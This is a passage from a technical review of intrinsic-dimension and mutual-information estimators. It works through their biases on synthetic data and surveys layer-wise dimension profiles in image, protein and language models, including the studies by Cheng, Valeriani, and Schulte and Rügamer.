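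The limit applies to guarantees that hold for every distribution. Stronger assumptions about the data could support a larger bound, and an estimator with no guarantee can return any value. McAllester and Stratos suggest an estimator with no guarantee. It trains one model to predict a variable with access to the other variable and a second model to predict it without that access, then subtracts the first model's loss from the second's. The result is neither an upper nor a lower bound, but in their experiments on artificial data it did better than existing lower bounds.

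The limit hardly matters for a multiple-choice label, which has only 2 bits (1.4 nats) of entropy, but it does matter when Y is something like the full text of a solution, whose entropy may be hundreds of bits. A researcher with a few thousand solved problems cannot prove that hidden states share that much information with the text, whichever estimator they choose.

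## Tests on data with known answers

Researchers can measure an estimator's error by running it on artificial data whose dimension or mutual information they know. In such tests, neighbour-based estimators slightly underestimate dimension when the true value is around ten, and their estimates are far too low when it is in the hundreds. The KSG estimator of mutual information cannot return values above a maximum that depends on the sample size, and it can return zero for strongly related variables if their scales differ.

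### Solid balls

Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 points uniformly from solid balls of various dimensions, with 20 datasets for each dimension, and applied TwoNN and the Levina–Bickel estimator with k = 20. Both underestimated the dimension, and the error grew sharply as the true dimension rose. Changing k did not eliminate the error. Earlier papers had acknowledged the underestimation, but they usually demonstrated it in low dimensions, where it looks minor.

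An approximate calculation for balls with 5,000 points shows the size of the error.

| True dimension | TwoNN | Levina–Bickel, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | 32 |
| 100 | 55 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 215 | 185 |

The estimates are low because of the geometry of high-dimensional balls. Almost all the points are close to the surface, and the directions from the centre to any two of them are nearly at right angles. If the radius is 1 and u is the cosine of the angle between two such directions, the squared distance between the points is about 2 − 2u. In 1,000 dimensions u is typically about 0.03 in size, so most pairs are close to √2, or 1.41, apart. Even the nearest of 5,000 points has a u of about 0.11, which puts it 1.33 away, and a ball of that radius extends far beyond the edge of the data. The second neighbour is then about 0.5% farther away than the first on average. In the formula behind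 TwoNN, 1,000 dimensions would give a gap of 0.1%, and a gap of 0.5% corresponds to about 200 dimensions, so TwoNN returns about 200. The Levina–Bickel estimate is lower still because it uses more distant neighbours.

Schulte and Rügamer also kept the true dimension at 50 and varied the ambient dimension, which made little difference to either estimator. This is expected if the ball lies flat in the larger space, since the distances between its points don't change. Extra coordinates do affect the estimates if they contain noise.

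In principle, we could correct an estimate by finding the dimension of the ball that would have produced it. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* describes an estimator, MiND_KL, that does something similar. It simulates points from a ball of each candidate dimension and picks the dimension whose neighbour distances best match the data. According to the survey, this is poorly motivated when the data's shape doesn't resemble a ball. Nobody knows the shape of a cloud of hidden states in advance.

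### The score of pure noise

Papers on hidden states often compare an estimated dimension of 20 or 50 with an ambient dimension of 4,096. It is better to compare it with the same method's estimate for noise that fills all 4,096 dimensions.

Suppose each of N points has D independent coordinates, each drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1. From a typical point, the squared distance to another has a mean of 2D and a standard deviation of √(6D). The distance itself therefore clusters near √(2D), with a spread of

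√(6D) / (2√(2D)) = √3/2 ≈ 0.87.

The spread doesn't depend on D. With D = 4,096, most pairs of points are about 90.5 apart, give or take 0.87.

A point's nearest neighbour comes from the extreme lower end of this distribution, roughly the distance that only one point in N falls below. For N = 500 this is 2.9 standard deviations below the average, or about 88. The average gap between the first and second neighbours is about 0.87/h, where h is the hazard rate of the normal distribution at that level, meaning its density there divided by the probability 1/N of a more extreme value. For N = 500, h is 3.17. The logarithm of the ratio of the two distances is about the gap divided by the distance, and TwoNN returns the inverse of its average:

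d̂ ≈ 88 × 3.17 / 0.87 ≈ 320.

With N = 100, the same calculation gives about 270. This is less than a tenth of the ambient dimension, even though the data are noise that varies equally in all 4,096 directions. An estimate far below 4,096 is therefore not evidence of a manifold.

We can check this calculation against data from Salvatore and colleagues. Starting from random noise, they generated images that a classifier confidently assigns to a class, and most of these images still look like noise. For small images with 3,072 coordinates, the participation ratio was about 3,060, so the images varied almost equally in every direction. TwoNN, however, gave about 500. For larger images with 150,528 coordinates, the participation ratio was above 135,000 and TwoNN gave about 3,450. If we adapt the calculation to coordinates spread uniformly between 0 and 1 and use a million samples, it predicts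 TwoNN estimates of about 480 for the small images and 3,480 for the larger ones.

The estimate for noise rises only slowly with more data. For D = 4,096, the calculation gives about 400 with 10,000 points and 490 with a million. Salvatore and colleagues likewise found that their estimates rose roughly with the logarithm of the sample size and had not levelled off at a million samples. The ranking of networks stayed the same as the sample grew, which gives some support to comparing estimates from samples of equal size, even when the estimates are too low.

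The support is limited, because the score also depends on how evenly the variance is spread. For Gaussian noise with unequal variances, the same calculation gives a ratio of typical distance to spread of 1.63 √PR, where the participation ratio, PR, replaces D. Noise with a participation ratio of 100 would get a TwoNN score of roughly 40 from 500 points, even if it varied in all 4,096 directions. This cloud and the one with equal variances have the same true dimension and no curvature, yet their estimates differ by a factor of about eight. A fall in estimated dimension from one layer to the next, or from one group of answers to another, can therefore come entirely from a change in the variances.

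Estimates of about 10 for hidden states are far below the 270 to 400 for evenly spread noise, so the states have some structure. The comparison does not show whether uneven variance is enough to explain this structure or whether the points also lie near a curved surface.

### Edges, curvature and uneven density

The estimators assume that points near x are evenly spread over a flat surface with no edge. To see what happens when this is false, we can double the radius of a ball around x and measure how much more of the data it contains. For one-dimensional data the amount should double, which gives an estimated dimension of log₂ 2 = 1.

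| One-dimensional data | Radius | Growth in data | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line segment, 0.1 from the end | 0.1 to 0.2 | 1.5 times | 0.58 |
| Circle of radius 1 | 1 to 2 | 3 times | 1.58 |
| Normal distribution, at the centre | 1 to 2 | 1.4 times | 0.48 |
| Normal distribution, 3 standard deviations out | 1 to 2 | 7 times | 2.80 |

Edges lower the estimate because part of the larger ball is empty. Curvature raises it here because the larger ball reaches the far side of the circle. On a smaller scale the circle is nearly straight, and increasing the radius from 0.1 to 0.2 gives an estimate of 1.002. Uneven density can raise or lower the estimate, depending on whether the ball expands into denser or sparser regions.

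*A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* reports that these errors don't always grow with k in its tests, although it starts from the natural expectation that they will. One possible reason is that errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If so, a curve of estimates that stays flat as k changes may reflect cancellation rather than accuracy.

Noise raises the estimate more when neighbours are closer together. In the earlier example, noise separates identical points by about 0.9. Suppose the same noise is added to points on a 20-dimensional surface, where neighbours are 1 unit apart. The two distances add as squares, so the squared distance between neighbours rises from 1 to about 1.82. Because the noise adds almost the same amount to the squared distance of every pair, the ratio of second to first neighbour distances moves closer to 1, and the estimate rises by a factor of about 1.82,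 from 20 to 36. If the neighbours were 5 units apart, the factor would be only 1.03.

A different error arises when points depend on one another, as the successive hidden states of a chain of thought do. Suppose a trajectory moves along a straight line in nearly equal steps, so that each point's two nearest neighbours are the states just before and just after it. If one of these neighbours is always 10% farther away than the other, the ratio of the distances is 1.10 and TwoNN returns 1/ln 1.10, or about 10.5, although a line has dimension 1. With perfectly equal steps, the ratio is 1 and the estimate is infinite. An estimate for a single trajectory may therefore depend more on how regular the steps are than on how many directions the computation moves in. A researcher can check this by excluding each state's immediate predecessors and successors from its list of neighbours.

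### How far the tests carry over to hidden states

*A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* tests estimators on a standard collection of artificial surfaces with intrinsic dimensions from 1 to 70, in spaces of 3 to 96 dimensions. Some surfaces are flat, some have constant curvature and some have varying curvature. Their intrinsic dimensions cover the range that researchers usually report for language models, but the spaces have far fewer than 4,096 dimensions.

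The survey also reports a search for the best settings for each estimator on each dataset, such as the number of neighbours, k, or the threshold above which an eigenvalue counts as large. The search often led to overfitting, meaning that settings that worked well on one dataset did poorly on others. Many estimators may therefore not generalise much beyond the datasets they have been tested on. This is a serious problem for hidden states, which have no known answer to tune the settings against. A researcher who tries several values of k and keeps the one that gives the clearest result cannot tell whether it is also the most accurate.

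More data would reduce most of these errors, but the amount required grows exponentially with the dimension. The survey illustrates this with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about mapping points into fewer dimensions. Any N points can be mapped into about

8 ln N / ε²

dimensions without changing any distance between them by more than a fraction ε. For 1,000 points and ε = 0.25, this is 884 dimensions. A thousand hidden states that really vary in 4,096 directions could thus be rearranged in 884 without any distance changing by more than a quarter. Because N appears inside a logarithm, doubling the number of dimensions the lemma requires means squaring the sample, from a thousand points to a million. Distances in a small sample contain little evidence of very high dimension, whichever estimator a researcher applies to them.

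Dimension estimates are much more reliable at low dimensions. For *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) computed the dimension of embeddings from 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins, using 50,000 structures from most of their datasets. The values for molecules and materials were mostly between about 5 and 10. The Levina–Bickel estimates hardly changed as k went from 5 to 1,000, and they agreed closely with TwoNN. With so many points and so few dimensions, even the 1,000th neighbour may be close enough for the assumptions to hold approximately. Varying k is a weaker check on a reasoning dataset with a few hundred answers, because it covers a narrower range of scales.

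### Benchmarks for mutual information

To test an estimator of mutual information, researchers need pairs of variables whose true mutual information they can calculate. They usually choose Gaussian variables because there is an exact formula for their mutual information, but an estimator that does well on them may fail on other distributions.

In 2023, Paweł Czyż and colleagues created more varied tests by using the fact that recoding either variable one-to-one leaves the mutual information unchanged. For example, two Gaussian numbers with a correlation of 0.9 share 0.83 nats, and they still do after each is cubed. By bending and stretching variables, the team obtained distributions with curved shapes, long tails and many coordinates, all with known answers. No estimator did best on all 40 problems in their benchmark. KSG was accurate for variables with few coordinates, but it was less accurate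 when there were many coordinates and only a few were related.

Hidden states may well be of this last kind. Suppose one of 100 coordinates is related to the answer and the other 99 vary independently. KSG finds neighbours using all 100, so two neighbouring states can differ greatly in the coordinate that matters. Their answers are then no more alike than those of two random states, and the estimate is close to zero even if the true mutual information is large. A linear probe trained on enough data could find the coordinate easily.

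Kyungeun Lee and Wonjong Rhee extended such tests to images and sentence embeddings in 2024. They pair two random examples from the same class, such as two pictures of the digit 7. If the examples share only their class, and the class can be identified from either one, their mutual information equals the entropy of the class, which is 2.30 nats for ten equally common classes. These pairs resemble hidden states more closely than Gaussian data do, although the shared information is still a simple label.

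In 2025, Eslam Abdelaleem, K. Michael Martini and Ilya Nemenman reported that neural estimators can be reliable on small samples of high-dimensional data if the data have an accurate low-dimensional description. They also proposed checks for detecting unreliable estimates. Hidden states may have such a low-dimensional description if the reasoning-manifold hypothesis is correct, but a researcher can't assume the hypothesis to justify an estimate meant to support it.

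### The largest value KSG can return

KSG's estimate is highest when n_z and n_y, the counts of hidden states and answers closer than ε, are lowest. But they can't both be arbitrarily low. The k − 1 nearer neighbours are closer than ε in both the hidden state and the answer, so each count is at least k − 1. The k-th neighbour is exactly ε away in one of the two and, barring ties, closer in the other, which adds one to one of the counts. The smallest possible value of ψ(n_z + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1) is therefore ψ(k) + ψ(k + 1). The KSG formula subtracts the average of this sum from ψ(k) + ψ(N), so the estimate can never exceed

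ψ(N) − ψ(k + 1).

In the earlier example with five pairs and k = 1, the maximum is 1.51 − 0.42 = 1.08 nats, not far above the estimate of 0.88. With k = 5, the maximum depends on sample size as follows.

| Number of pairs | Largest possible estimate (nats) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.89 |
| 500 | 4.51 |
| 1,000 | 5.20 |
| 10,000 | 7.50 |

Suppose a model gets 500 questions right and 100 wrong, and the hidden states are equally strongly related to the correct answers in both groups. If the relationship is strong enough for the estimates to reach their maximum, the estimate for the right answers is 1.6 nats higher only because there are more of them. Estimates of weaker relationships are also affected, because neighbours in the smaller group are farther apart, which makes the assumption of constant density less accurate.

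The maximum KSG estimate can also be lower than the true value. If 500 equally likely questions all have different answers and produce different hidden states, the mutual information is ln 500, or 6.2 nats, but KSG can't return more than 4.5 nats.

In 2015, Shuyang Gao, Greg Ver Steeg and Aram Galstyan proved that KSG and related estimators need sample sizes that grow exponentially with the true mutual information. Strongly related pairs lie along a thin strip, but KSG treats them as spread evenly through the box around each point. The researchers proposed a correction that uses principal component analysis to find the strip's direction near each point.

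This limit can matter for vectors even when their individual coordinates are not extremely closely related. Suppose two vectors each contain 20 numbers, and each number in one has a correlation of 0.9 with its counterpart in the other and is independent of the rest. Their mutual information is 20 × 0.83, or 16.6 nats, more than three times the maximum KSG can return for 1,000 pairs. With k = 5, the sample would have to contain about 90 million pairs before KSG could return the correct value.

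### How differences in scale can hide a relationship

KSG uses the larger of the two distances, so if the hidden states are all much farther apart than the answers, the hidden states alone determine ε. Every answer is then closer than ε, so n_y = N − 1. Only the k − 1 nearer neighbours have hidden states closer than ε, so n_z = k − 1. The formula becomes

Î = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ψ(k) − ψ(N) = 0.

The estimate is exactly zero, however strongly the two variables are related. In the five-pair example, multiplying every z by 100 lowers the estimate from 0.88 nats to zero, although the true mutual information doesn't change. The estimate is also zero if the distances between answers are much larger than those between hidden states and no two answers coincide.

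This could easily distort a comparison between layers. Text embeddings often have length 1, so any two are at most 2 apart. Schulte and Rügamer found that the last-token states of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B grow longer from layer to layer, as do the distances between neighbours. If a researcher applied KSG to such states without rescaling them, the estimate would tend to fall with depth, and it would be zero in any layer where all the relevant distances exceeded 2. The researcher could easily mistake this for a loss of information about the answer.

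Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, a common way of preparing data, still leaves distances on different scales when the vectors have different numbers of coordinates. Two random hidden states with 4,096 standardised coordinates are typically about √(2 × 4,096), or 90, apart, while two embeddings with 384 standardised coordinates are about 28 apart. It is better to multiply each whole set of vectors by a constant so that typical neighbour distances are similar. The estimate will still depend somewhat on the constant, so the researcher should choose a rule for setting it before looking at the results and apply the same rule to every layer and group. Repeating the calculation with the constant halved and doubled shows how much the estimate changes.

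### Controls for studies of hidden states

When comparing two groups of answers, a researcher should use the same number from each. If there are 500 right answers and 100 wrong ones, one can draw 100 of the right answers at random, compute the estimate, and repeat this many times. The spread of the results shows how much the estimate varies by chance. Using equal groups gives KSG the same maximum for both and removes the direct effect of sample size on TwoNN. It doesn't remove the effects of shape, so a difference in estimated dimension may still come from a difference in how the variance is distributed.

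To get a baseline for mutual information, the researcher shuffles the answers among the hidden states and reruns the whole procedure, including any training of probes or compression networks. The shuffled pairs have no real relationship, so their estimates show what the method returns by chance. If the true pairing doesn't score higher than nearly all of, say, 1,000 shuffles, there is no evidence of a relationship. A higher score shows only that the states and answers are related, perhaps because both reflect the topic of the question. Shuffling answers only among questions on the same topic is a stricter test. To test a difference in dimension between right and wrong answers, one can instead shuffle the labels "right" and "wrong", keeping the group sizes fixed.

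The corresponding baseline for dimension is Gaussian noise with the same covariance matrix and number of points as the hidden states. This noise has the same variances and linear correlations but no curvature or separate clusters. If the estimated dimension of the hidden states is about the same as that of the noise, the estimate provides no evidence for a curved manifold. If it is much lower, the hidden states have additional structure, which could come from a manifold, clusters or near-duplicate texts.

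The covariance matrix has to be estimated from a much larger sample than the one under study. With 500 points of evenly spread noise in 4,096 dimensions, the sample covariance has a participation ratio of only about 450, so new noise generated from it would get a TwoNN score of about 100, compared with 320 for the original points. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* describes a simpler alternative, originally developed for judging principal component analysis results. It shuffles the values within each coordinate independently, which preserves each coordinate's variance without estimating the covariance. But it destroys the linear correlations, so a score below this baseline could simply mean that the coordinates are correlated.

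A researcher should report estimates at several scales and from more than one estimator. To change the scale, one can vary k, use Gride's pairs of more distant neighbours, or repeat the calculation on a half and a quarter of the points. If the estimate keeps rising as points are added, it is better to treat it as a lower bound. Agreement between estimators is reassuring only if they have different weaknesses. TwoNN and Levina–Bickel both underestimate the dimension of high-dimensional balls. According to the survey, WODCap performs very similarly to Levina–Bickel, even though it uses overlaps between groups of neighbours instead of distances. To detect a bias that the estimators share, one can run them on artificial data with a known dimension and the same number of points, ambient dimension and noise level as the hidden states.

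## Layer-by-layer measurements in trained networks

In a trained network, the estimated intrinsic dimension usually rises in the early or middle layers and then falls. This profile appears in networks for images, proteins and text. In language models, it also coincides with the layers where information about grammar and meaning becomes easy to extract. Researchers disagree about whether the estimates count directions of variation or reflect something else about the shape of the cloud of representations. There was a similar dispute earlier about what mutual information estimates measure.

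### The information plane

In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) plotted each layer T of a network as a point. The horizontal axis is I(X;T), the mutual information between the layer and the input, and the vertical axis is I(T;Y), the mutual information between the layer and the correct label. They called this plot the information plane and followed the points through training.

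Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used a network that was tiny by today's standards. It had up to seven hidden layers, narrowing from 12 neurons to 2, and its neurons applied tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. Each input was a string of 12 binary digits with a yes-or-no label, so the calculation could include every possible input. To calculate mutual information, they divided each neuron's output range into 30 equal bins. They repeated the procedure with 50 random sets of starting weights.

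The layers first gained information about the label and then, in a much longer phase, lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby believed that this compression was largely why deep networks did not overfit.

However, the exact mutual information between input and layer is constant in such a network, so the binning must have caused the fall. According to a footnote in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Goldfeld and colleagues pointed out that the plotted quantity is I(X;Bin(T)), where Bin(T) records only the bin containing each neuron's output. Since the input determines the bins, this quantity equals the entropy of Bin(T), which falls when more inputs share the same bins.

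The tanh function makes such sharing likely. The highest of the 30 bins runs from 0.933 to 1, and tanh sends every number above 1.68 into it. If the number a neuron feeds into tanh is normally distributed across the inputs with a standard deviation of 1, the entropy of the bins is about 4.9 bits, almost the maximum for 30 bins. If training then makes the neuron's weights ten times larger, 87% of the inputs land in the highest or lowest bin and the entropy drops to about 2 bits. ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, has no upper limit, so with bins of fixed width, larger weights spread its positive outputs over more bins.

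In 2018, critics attributed the compression phase to this saturation of tanh. According to *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022), the original authors responded during public peer review by disputing the critics' method of estimating mutual information. The 2022 paper also used variational inference to draw the information plane of a network that classifies handwritten digits, and found both phases. *Information Theoretic Interpretation of Deep learning* (2018) describes a case with Gaussian-like inputs and random labels in which compression happens at the same time as fitting. Something like compression can thus appear outside the original experiment, but its presence and timing depend on the activation function, the data and the estimator, which makes it a poor general explanation of why networks avoid overfitting.

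### Image classifiers

In 2019, Alessio Ansuini and colleagues used TwoNN to estimate the dimension of each layer in image classifiers. Schulte and Rügamer repeated the analysis on pretrained versions of AlexNet, VGG and ResNet. They used the same kind of data, 500 photographs from each of the seven largest categories in ImageNet. The estimates rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones, a shape that researchers often call a hunchback. They also rose when Schulte and Rügamer analyzed each category separately, so the rise does not come from mixing categories.

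In Ansuini and colleagues' classifiers, the estimated intrinsic dimension at the output ranged from 13 to 24 and correlated with accuracy. This correlation is one of the main reasons later researchers took the layer-by-layer profile seriously. A biased measure can still rank networks usefully, so the correlation doesn't depend on the estimates being correct.

In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, convolutional networks learn an artificial task whose inputs have a known hierarchical structure, and the estimated dimension falls from each layer to the next. Whether the estimate rises therefore depends on the data as well as on the estimator. One possible reason for the rise with real images is that they vary much more in some directions than in others, like the long strip in the earlier example.

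### Protein and image transformers

In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023), Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues looked for the same profile in transformers. They studied ESM-2, a family of protein language models whose tokens are amino acids, and Image GPT, which predicts the next colour token in an image. They averaged each layer's hidden states over the tokens, so each protein or image gave one point per layer, and applied TwoNN to 25,299 proteins and 90,000 photographs.

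| Model | Parameters | Estimate at the first peak | Estimate after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 | 35 million | about 20 | 5 to 7 |
| ESM-2 | 650 million | about 25 | 5 to 7 |
| ESM-2 | 3 billion | about 32 | 5 to 7 |
| Image GPT | 76 million | about 25 | about 22 |
| Image GPT | 455 million | 28 | about 22 |
| Image GPT | 1.4 billion | 32 | about 22 |

Larger models have higher peaks in intrinsic dimension, but models of the same family have similar values after the peak. In the protein models, the peak occupies roughly the first third of the layers, followed by a long plateau and then a rise back towards the value at the input. Valeriani and colleagues attribute the final rise to the training task. ESM-2 learns to fill in missing amino acids, so its last layers have to recover details of the input. The two larger Image GPT models have a second, shallower peak near the end.

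The protein plateau can be checked against an independent estimate, which is rare. An earlier study computed distances directly from alignments of protein sequences, without a neural network, and obtained dimensions between 6 and 12. Estimators are also most reliable at such low values. The dimension at the plateau may therefore be close to the actual number of ways in which related proteins vary. The case for interpreting the peak this way is weaker.

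Valeriani and colleagues also measured how many of each point's nearest neighbours remain its neighbours in the next layer. In the protein models, about half remain during the first 40% of the layers, while over 90% remain on the plateau in the larger models. The network therefore rearranges the points most at the peak. Before training, the intrinsic-dimension profile is flat. In the 650-million-parameter protein model, the peak in the early layers forms first, and the dimension on the plateau drops later, mostly between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps.

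Neighbouring points most often share an image category or protein superfamily in the low-dimensional layers after the first peak. Valeriani and colleagues therefore recommend using the minimum of the profile to choose a layer for other tasks, a method that requires no labels.

### The high-dimensional phase in language models

Cheng and colleagues studied OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B. They took five sets of 10,000 sequences from each of three collections (books, Wikipedia articles and a mixture called the Pile) and applied Gride to the last-token states. They chose the number of neighbours for each layer by eye, but they report that their estimates are robust to changes of scale.

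In four of the models, the estimate starts to climb at around layer 6 or 7 and has mostly come down by layer 20. In OPT, the high phase lasts from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five have a second, usually smaller peak near the end. Sequences of 128 tokens gave very similar results in the two models on which Cheng and colleagues tested them. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, also reports a recurring profile in six smaller models, with estimates between 1% and 3% of the ambient dimension.

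Two controls show that the main peak depends on what the model has learned. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words in the collections, which preserves word frequencies but destroys grammar and meaning, the estimated intrinsic dimension stayed low in every layer. The profile was also low in early training checkpoints of Pythia, and it grew higher and more peaked as training continued. The peak therefore cannot come from the architecture or the choice of words alone.

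To find out what changes at the peak, Cheng and colleagues used a measure called information imbalance. For each sequence, they found its nearest neighbour in layer A and that neighbour's rank by distance in layer B. The measure is the average rank multiplied by 2/N, where N is the number of sequences. It is close to 0 if neighbours in A are also neighbours in B, and about 1 if A gives no information about B. With 10,000 sequences, a value of 0.1 means that the nearest neighbour in A is on average the 500th nearest in B.

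Sequences that are neighbours at the peak tend to be far apart in the first layer, so by the peak the model has regrouped them by something other than their initial vectors. The peak layers of different models also predict one another's neighbours well, with values below 0.1. This suggests that the models group sequences in similar ways there, despite their different designs and training data.

Probes, small networks trained on the hidden states, give a more direct idea of what these layers contain. During the dimension peak, they become worse at recovering surface features, such as sentence length, but reach their best or nearly best accuracy at detecting swapped words, words that don't fit the meaning, and clauses in the wrong order. Simple classifiers of sentiment and toxicity also approach their final accuracy during the peak. The timing could be coincidental, since many quantities change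 somewhere in the middle of a 32-layer network. The most convincing case is OPT, where both the dimension peak and the improvement in the probes come late.

The link between the profile and model quality is weaker. Cheng and colleagues compared the profile with surprisal, the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the actual next token, which is lower for better models. Across 15 combinations of model and text collection, surprisal tended to be lower when the peak came earlier (rank correlation 0.65, p = 0.01) and, less clearly, when the peak was higher (−0.46, p = 0.09). But the 15 combinations come from only five models, and results from the same model on different collections are not independent. With five independent data points, even a perfect rank correlation would have a p-value of about 0.017, so the reported p-value of 0.01 probably overstates the evidence.

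Cheng and colleagues found that meaning emerges while the dimension is high, whereas the earlier work by Valeriani and colleagues found that it emerges as the dimension falls. Cheng and colleagues suggest that differences in method may partly explain this, because Valeriani and colleagues averaged over tokens and judged each layer by its nearest neighbours. Suppose that last-token states vary equally in 30 directions, one of which separates positive from negative film reviews. A trained probe can find that direction, but all 30 directions determine which reviews are neighbours, so neighbours often differ in sentiment. If later layers shrink the other 29 directions, the probe does no better, but neighbours begin to share the same sentiment. A probe can therefore find information at the peak in dimension, even if that information dominates the distances between states only in later layers.

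### Tokens within one text

The intrinsic dimension of Viswanathan and colleagues' single-document clouds also peaks in the early to middle layers, but shuffling raises the peak instead of removing it. Documents with higher average surprisal tend to have higher-dimensional clouds. This correlation is strong in all four models they compare and appears even in the early layers.

In Cheng and colleagues' data, by contrast, higher dimension goes with lower surprisal. The two findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compare models and find that better ones separate texts in more directions, while Viswanathan and colleagues compare documents within a model and find that less predictable ones have more varied tokens. High dimension is therefore not good or bad in itself, and anyone who claims that "lower dimension means better processing" needs to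 specify which point cloud was measured and what was compared.

Viswanathan and colleagues also decoded a next-token prediction from each intermediate layer and calculated its entropy. In GPT-2 and Pythia, documents with higher-dimensional clouds tended to have more uncertain predictions, with correlations above 0.5 from the early or middle layers onwards. In Llama, the correlation was about −0.5 at around layer 20, and they do not explain why.

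### Which properties of a text move the estimate

Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2026) dispute the link with surprisal in *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*. They analysed 172,750 texts by people and language models, using clouds of tokens from Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-1.5B and RoBERTa. In their data, estimated intrinsic dimension correlates with a text's cross-entropy loss (another name for surprisal), but the correlation nearly disappears when they divide the loss by the text's length.

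Length can't explain Viswanathan and colleagues' result, because each of their clouds has 1,024 tokens and they use the average surprisal per token. The two groups therefore disagree about roughly the same quantity. They use different models, texts and estimators, and Pedashenko and colleagues' collection includes a lot of machine-written text. Without a study that varies these one at a time, it is unclear which of them matters.

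Pedashenko and colleagues mainly use persistent homology dimension. The usual version connects all the points with the shortest network of lines and measures how quickly its total length grows as points are added. Doubling the number of points multiplies the length by about 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.87 in ten. Across texts, these estimates correlate at more than 0.67 with estimates from three neighbour-based methods applied to the same hidden states. TwoNN agrees least with the rest. Comparisons between two texts can therefore depend on the estimator, even when the overall trends agree.

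The average dimension was about 7.5 to 8 for scientific and technical texts, 8 to 9 for news and encyclopaedia articles, and 9 to 10.5 for essays, opinions and stories. The genres ranked in nearly the same order for all three models. For 189 texts, each in three versions of increasing difficulty, the average rose from 9.5 for the elementary versions to 12.5 for the advanced ones.

Much of this may come from vocabulary. Estimates were higher for texts with more varied words and lower for texts whose sentences repeated the same words, while measures of grammar mattered little. Scientific prose repeats its technical terms, which would explain its low estimates. When Pedashenko and colleagues destroyed a text's meaning but preserved its pattern of repetition, the estimates barely changed. Text stuck in a loop gets the lowest estimates. A low dimension may therefore show only that a text repeats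 itself, and is weak evidence that a model has understood the text or found it simple.

Nearly all well-formed texts had estimates between 5 and 15, partly because Pedashenko and colleagues had removed texts shorter than 150 tokens and those with an estimate below 2 or above 18.

They also looked for causes inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Features of formal academic writing correlated with lower dimension, and features of personal, narrative or emotional writing with higher dimension, with correlations between about 0.3 and 0.43 in absolute value. Strengthening a feature while the model wrote changed the style as expected. For example, a plain explanation of a car's fuel problem became a research report or a story about a mechanic.

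To test whether style changes the dimension, Pedashenko and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite 40 human texts to match each feature's description. The personal and narrative styles raised the average estimate. Among the formal styles, some features raised it, while others lowered it or left it unchanged. In their abstract, they describe the effects as causal in both directions, but this experiment supports only the increase. Because they changed the text rather than the features inside the model, the experiment also doesn't show which internal features are responsible.

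### Neighbour distances and vector length

Schulte and Rügamer agree that the layer profile is real but interpret it differently. They passed 10,000 Wikipedia prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B and applied Gride to the last-token states. The estimates rose in the early layers, as in Cheng and colleagues' study. They then examined the neighbour distances from which Gride calculates its estimates.

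In all three models, these distances grow with depth. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grow by about the same amount, so their ratios move towards 1 and the estimate rises. For example, if a point's first two neighbours are at distances of 1.00 and 1.05, the ratio is 1.05 and the point contributes 1/ln 1.05, or 20.5, to TwoNN. If both distances increase by 1, the ratio falls to 1.025 and the contribution rises to 40.5. In later layers, the far distances grow slightly faster than the near ones, and the estimate declines a little.

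This description is correct, but it doesn't yet offer an alternative to the usual interpretation. An estimator that uses only ratios of distances rises only if the ratios move towards 1, which they would do if the dimension really increased. An alternative would have to explain why the distances change in this way.

Schulte and Rügamer rule out two possible reasons. The ambient dimension can't be responsible, because it is 4,096 in every layer of these models. A change in the angles between states can't be responsible either, because the average cosine similarity hardly varies with depth, staying at around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and around 0.8 in Pythia.

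The length of the vectors is a better match, since its curve across the layers closely follows that of the neighbour distances. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that a model adds information about each prompt's context to the last token's state, moving different prompts' states into different parts of the space. They think this expansion very likely drives the distances and, through them, the estimates.

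Lengthening every vector by the same factor doesn't change the estimate, because the ratios of distances stay the same. The estimate rises only if near distances grow relative to far ones, which can happen even when the vectors get shorter. In the convolutional networks that Schulte and Rügamer examined, the vectors tend to shorten with depth, partly because the layers have fewer neurons, yet the estimates still rise in the early layers.

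The estimate depends on how the new variation is distributed. Suppose a layer adds a component to each state that differs from prompt to prompt and varies in hundreds of directions. This component adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance, as the random noise did in the tests with known answers. Small distances then grow by a larger factor than large ones, so the estimate rises. The vectors also get longer, but only as a side effect. This mechanism would reconcile the results for language models with those for convolutional networks, because the added variation could also raise the estimate in a layer that shrinks its vectors overall.

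### The match with spectral entropy

Adding variation in many directions should also spread the cloud's variance more evenly across directions. Spectral entropy measures this evenness. In 2025, Oscar Skean and colleagues found that several entropy-based measures follow distinct patterns across layers in different architectures. Schulte and Rügamer argue that all of these measures essentially describe the distribution of a cloud's eigenvalues.

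Schulte and Rügamer therefore calculated the spectral entropy of their own clouds, after subtracting the mean. In the three language models, it rises steeply in the early layers and falls in the later ones, and its curve looks much like the dimension profile. They report the same resemblance in three vision transformers and four convolutional networks. They conclude that dimension estimates mainly reflect how variance is distributed over straight directions, rather than the dimension of a curved surface. This interpretation avoids the conflict with the Lipschitz theorem, because a layer can spread variance more evenly without adding a dimension.

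The size of the effect is plausible. For 10,000 points of Gaussian noise, the approximation used earlier gives a TwoNN score of roughly 18 when the participation ratio is 25 and roughly 50 when it is 100. This rise is as large as the ones in language models.

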